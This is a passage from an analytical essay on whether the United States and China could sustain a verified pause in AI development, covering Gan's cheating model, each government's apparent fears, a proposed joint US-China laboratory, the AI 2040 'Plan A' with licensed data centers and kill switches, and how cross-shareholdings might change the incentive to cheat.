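If the two countries are equally capable, one that cheats pulls ahead immediately, so the outcome depends on how large a lead it needs. The table gives Gan's results, with the lead measured in months of full-speed progress from the start of the pause.

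| Lead that would be decisive | Month until which an agreement can last |
|---|---|
| 6 months | It can't begin |
| 9 months | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 12.4 |
| 18 months | 22.8 |

This is similar to Powell's condition, in which a gap matters only once it is large enough for the leading side to attack, but it also takes into account how long the other side has to react. If a country needed a lead of a year and a half to disarm its rival, inspectors could probably catch it in time. If six months were enough, inspections would have to be much cheaper or faster than Gan assumes.

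The dates are only as reliable as the numbers used to calculate them, and Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. In the main example, drawing level with A's paused AI also counts as decisive, though it may not be. If B cheated from the first day and A waited the full 36 months, B would overtake A's paused AI. But A's research is so much faster that A would still be first to build AI better than the top human experts in every field, in month 39.6. B's cheating would then matter only if B could do something decisive with its temporary lead.

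### What Washington and Beijing seem to fear

According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American policy circles adopted the ideas after ChatGPT's release that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever got there first. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Anthropic, which expects transformative AI by 2028, has argued for limiting China's supply of chips so that the United States stays ahead through that year.

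American behavior has been less consistent. Rendall and colleagues take the sale of H200 chips to China as a sign that Washington has not always acted as if it were in a race. Some American scholars reject the idea of a race entirely, including the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*.

Lu Chuanying, of Tongji University, writes in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues, that China's strategy documents don't explicitly use the concept of AGI. According to Lu, China wants to spread AI through its industries and public services, while the United States concentrates on building the most capable models. Rendall and colleagues also find little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that "US-associated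 actors" created nearly all of the story that China is in this race.

This is weak evidence about what Beijing might be doing in secret. Scholars writing in English for a dialogue with Americans also have a reason to make China sound unthreatening. But a program to beat the United States to superintelligence would need enormous numbers of chips, and Beijing has been turning away most H200s.

Chinese companies may have more ambitious goals for AI than those in the government's documents. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. If so, they expect AI that can do people's work, but not AI that would let one country rule the others.

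In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) also reports that Chinese policymakers have prepared for some of these risks. But these risks concern what AI might do to everyone, rather than how the United States might use it.

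Chinese military analysts worry about American advantages. Qi Haotian, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, writes that AI could help the stronger side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces, and that the weaker side might feel it had to use its weapons before it lost them. Qi describes both countries as afraid of falling behind in military AI and unwilling to make concessions. Beijing may therefore fear for its nuclear forces, including its submarines, without believing that superintelligence would give the leader a decisive advantage.

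If these sources are a fair guide, a stake might sway Beijing more than Washington. China could see shares in an American developer mainly as a share of a very profitable industry, as long as it doubted that the developer would make the United States unassailable. Many Americans who expect a decisive lead would presumably want to stop a Chinese developer from getting one, however much of it they owned. They would also be reluctant to sell China shares in an American developer.

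Beijing's view could also change quickly. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting there is a race. An American promise about China's nuclear forces, such as the mutual pledge not to use nuclear weapons first that Qi favors, would more directly address what Chinese analysts say they fear than dividends would.

### One laboratory for two countries

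*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) starts from the fact that an AI model is computer code, so anyone who has it can copy it at almost no cost. If A gave B each new model, B would catch up at once and neither could dominate the other. But A could keep its best model secret and hand over a worse one.

They therefore want the two countries to run the world's best laboratory together. It would combine two leading developers, perhaps OpenAI and DeepSeek, and both governments would put their AI investment into it. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it separately for each country. As long as it stayed ahead of everyone else, each government would know it had the best AI available.

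This would give B much of what dividends can't, because B would have the AI that finds submarines as well as money from it. B would then have some of the non-transferable power, P. Having two versions also avoids much of the difficulty that Critch and Russell found in making a single AI serve owners with different beliefs.

However, chips can't be copied like models, and a country with few chips can run only a few copies of a model. Goldstein and Salib want the two countries to split the computing power that runs the AI roughly equally. By Kahl's figures, American companies have about 70 percent of the world's computing power and China has about 10 percent, so the American companies would have to give up 30 percentage points to leave each country with 40 percent. The two countries would probably end up arguing about relative gains in chips instead of models.

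Sharing the AI could also create new dangers. Each country's researchers would learn everything the laboratory knew and could use it in a secret project at home. Any flaw in the base model might end up in both countries' armies. Having equal AI wouldn't necessarily make either country safe. If AI gave the advantage to whoever struck first, each country could disarm the other by attacking first, so each would have a reason to do it.

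Shares in each other's developers would add little, since both countries would already own the laboratory. Money could still help if it went to the country giving up its lead. For example, China might accept 30 percent of the laboratory's profits in return for half of the computing power. But this would be a much bigger loss of position for Washington than selling China older chips.

### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published a plan for avoiding an AI race. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China sign an agreement in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They stop training new models for a time, then resume under joint rules. They pause again in 2035, when AI matches the top human experts, and restart in 2040.

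Under Plan A, each country would declare its computing power and move its chips to licensed data centers, where the other side's auditors could check how the chips are used. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the monitoring technology would take one or two years to develop. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says companies would also have to publish their algorithms. If the deal collapsed, the countries could disable or destroy the data centers before either used them to race ahead. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

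These kill switches would protect the balance of power, unlike Bostrom's, which were meant to protect investors. B could tolerate American data centers without trusting American intentions if it knew how to disable them. Publishing algorithms would also narrow the gap, because Chinese companies would no longer have to rediscover or steal them.

The inspections wouldn't have to find every chip. Astral Codex Ten predicts that the United States could account for at least 98.5 percent of China's chips. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so the missing 1.5 percent could support research at about 12 percent of full speed. Even if its hidden stock of chips grew as fast as the legal one, a secret project of that size would need roughly 38 months to make the progress the whole country could make in 12, which would give inspectors about three times as long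 to find it.

Better algorithms could undo an arrangement that relies on licensed data centers. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement worries that researchers might discover and publish a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware, which would make those data centers much less important. Another points out that if only the two governments knew of such a method, both could use it secretly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that AI will eventually advance without big data centers, so plans that depend on controlling them will probably work only temporarily.

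Closing the gap may also make the agreement harder to keep. A leader with a large advantage in research has more time to respond to cheating. In Gan's model, if B had as much computing power as A and didn't need to copy A's ideas, it could make up a six-month lag in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring B would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A transparent plan should make monitoring cheaper, but Plan A's second pause is supposed to last 60 months, more than three times as long as the agreement in the main example.

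The power to disable data centers is risky too. If one country could switch off its rival's computing before the rival could respond, it might be tempted to do so in a crisis.

The plan also leaves some of the politics unsettled. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A has no real decision procedures. Auditors may agree on what a data center is doing while their governments disagree about whether it is safe. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Washington would refuse the very terms that would attract Beijing, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up. Beijing would see a deal that protected a decisive American lead as containment.

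Friedman's objection is about relative gains, but from the side that is ahead, since the United States would have to accept losing much of its lead. The American government might do that if it thought a race would probably end in disaster. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, thinks loss of control is more likely than not under present conditions, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

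The two governments have agreed to much less so far. After meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026, Trump said they would "do some joint guardrails", and China's account gave few details. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao thinks sweeping agreements may be unrealistic while trust is so low, and recommends small steps such as exchanges on safety testing and a way to communicate about AI accidents. These steps might prevent a misunderstanding, but they wouldn't change who is ahead.

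### Adding shares to a pause

A stake might help more in a verified pause than in a race, because in a pause it only has to make cheating less tempting. Gan doesn't consider shareholdings, but the model's payoffs give a rough idea of their effect. Suppose that half of what a country gains by controlling advanced AI is money and half is power, that each country owns 20 percent of the other's developer, and that the winner honors the shares.

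The payoff from successful cheating falls from 3.2 to about 2.9. The chance of catching a cheater in time then needs to be only 20 percent instead of 32, and the shortest workable response window falls from 6.9 months to 4.1. In the main example, the agreement could last until month 32 instead of month 19, the same extension as halving the cost of inspections would give. If a six-month lead were decisive, two equal rivals could keep a pause going for almost eight months, whereas without the shares they couldn't start one. If money were only a fifth of the gain, the same shares would extend the agreement in the main example only to about month 24.

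A larger stake isn't always better. In the same example, if each country owned more than 25 percent of the other's developer, a country that caught its rival cheating would do better to keep its dividends and let the rival win than to restart a dangerous race. The rival would know this and cheat. The problem disappears at about 44 percent, where a country does worse by cheating than by cooperating, even if nobody is watching.

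Gan finds a similar problem without any shares when a race is extremely dangerous. If racing carried an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, A would rather let B cheat than race in response, so its threat to restart wouldn't deter B. The threat becomes believable only after six months of safety research have made a race more survivable. Inspections that catch cheating are of little use if the country that paid for them would rather not respond, and either fear of disaster or a generous dividend can make it reluctant to.
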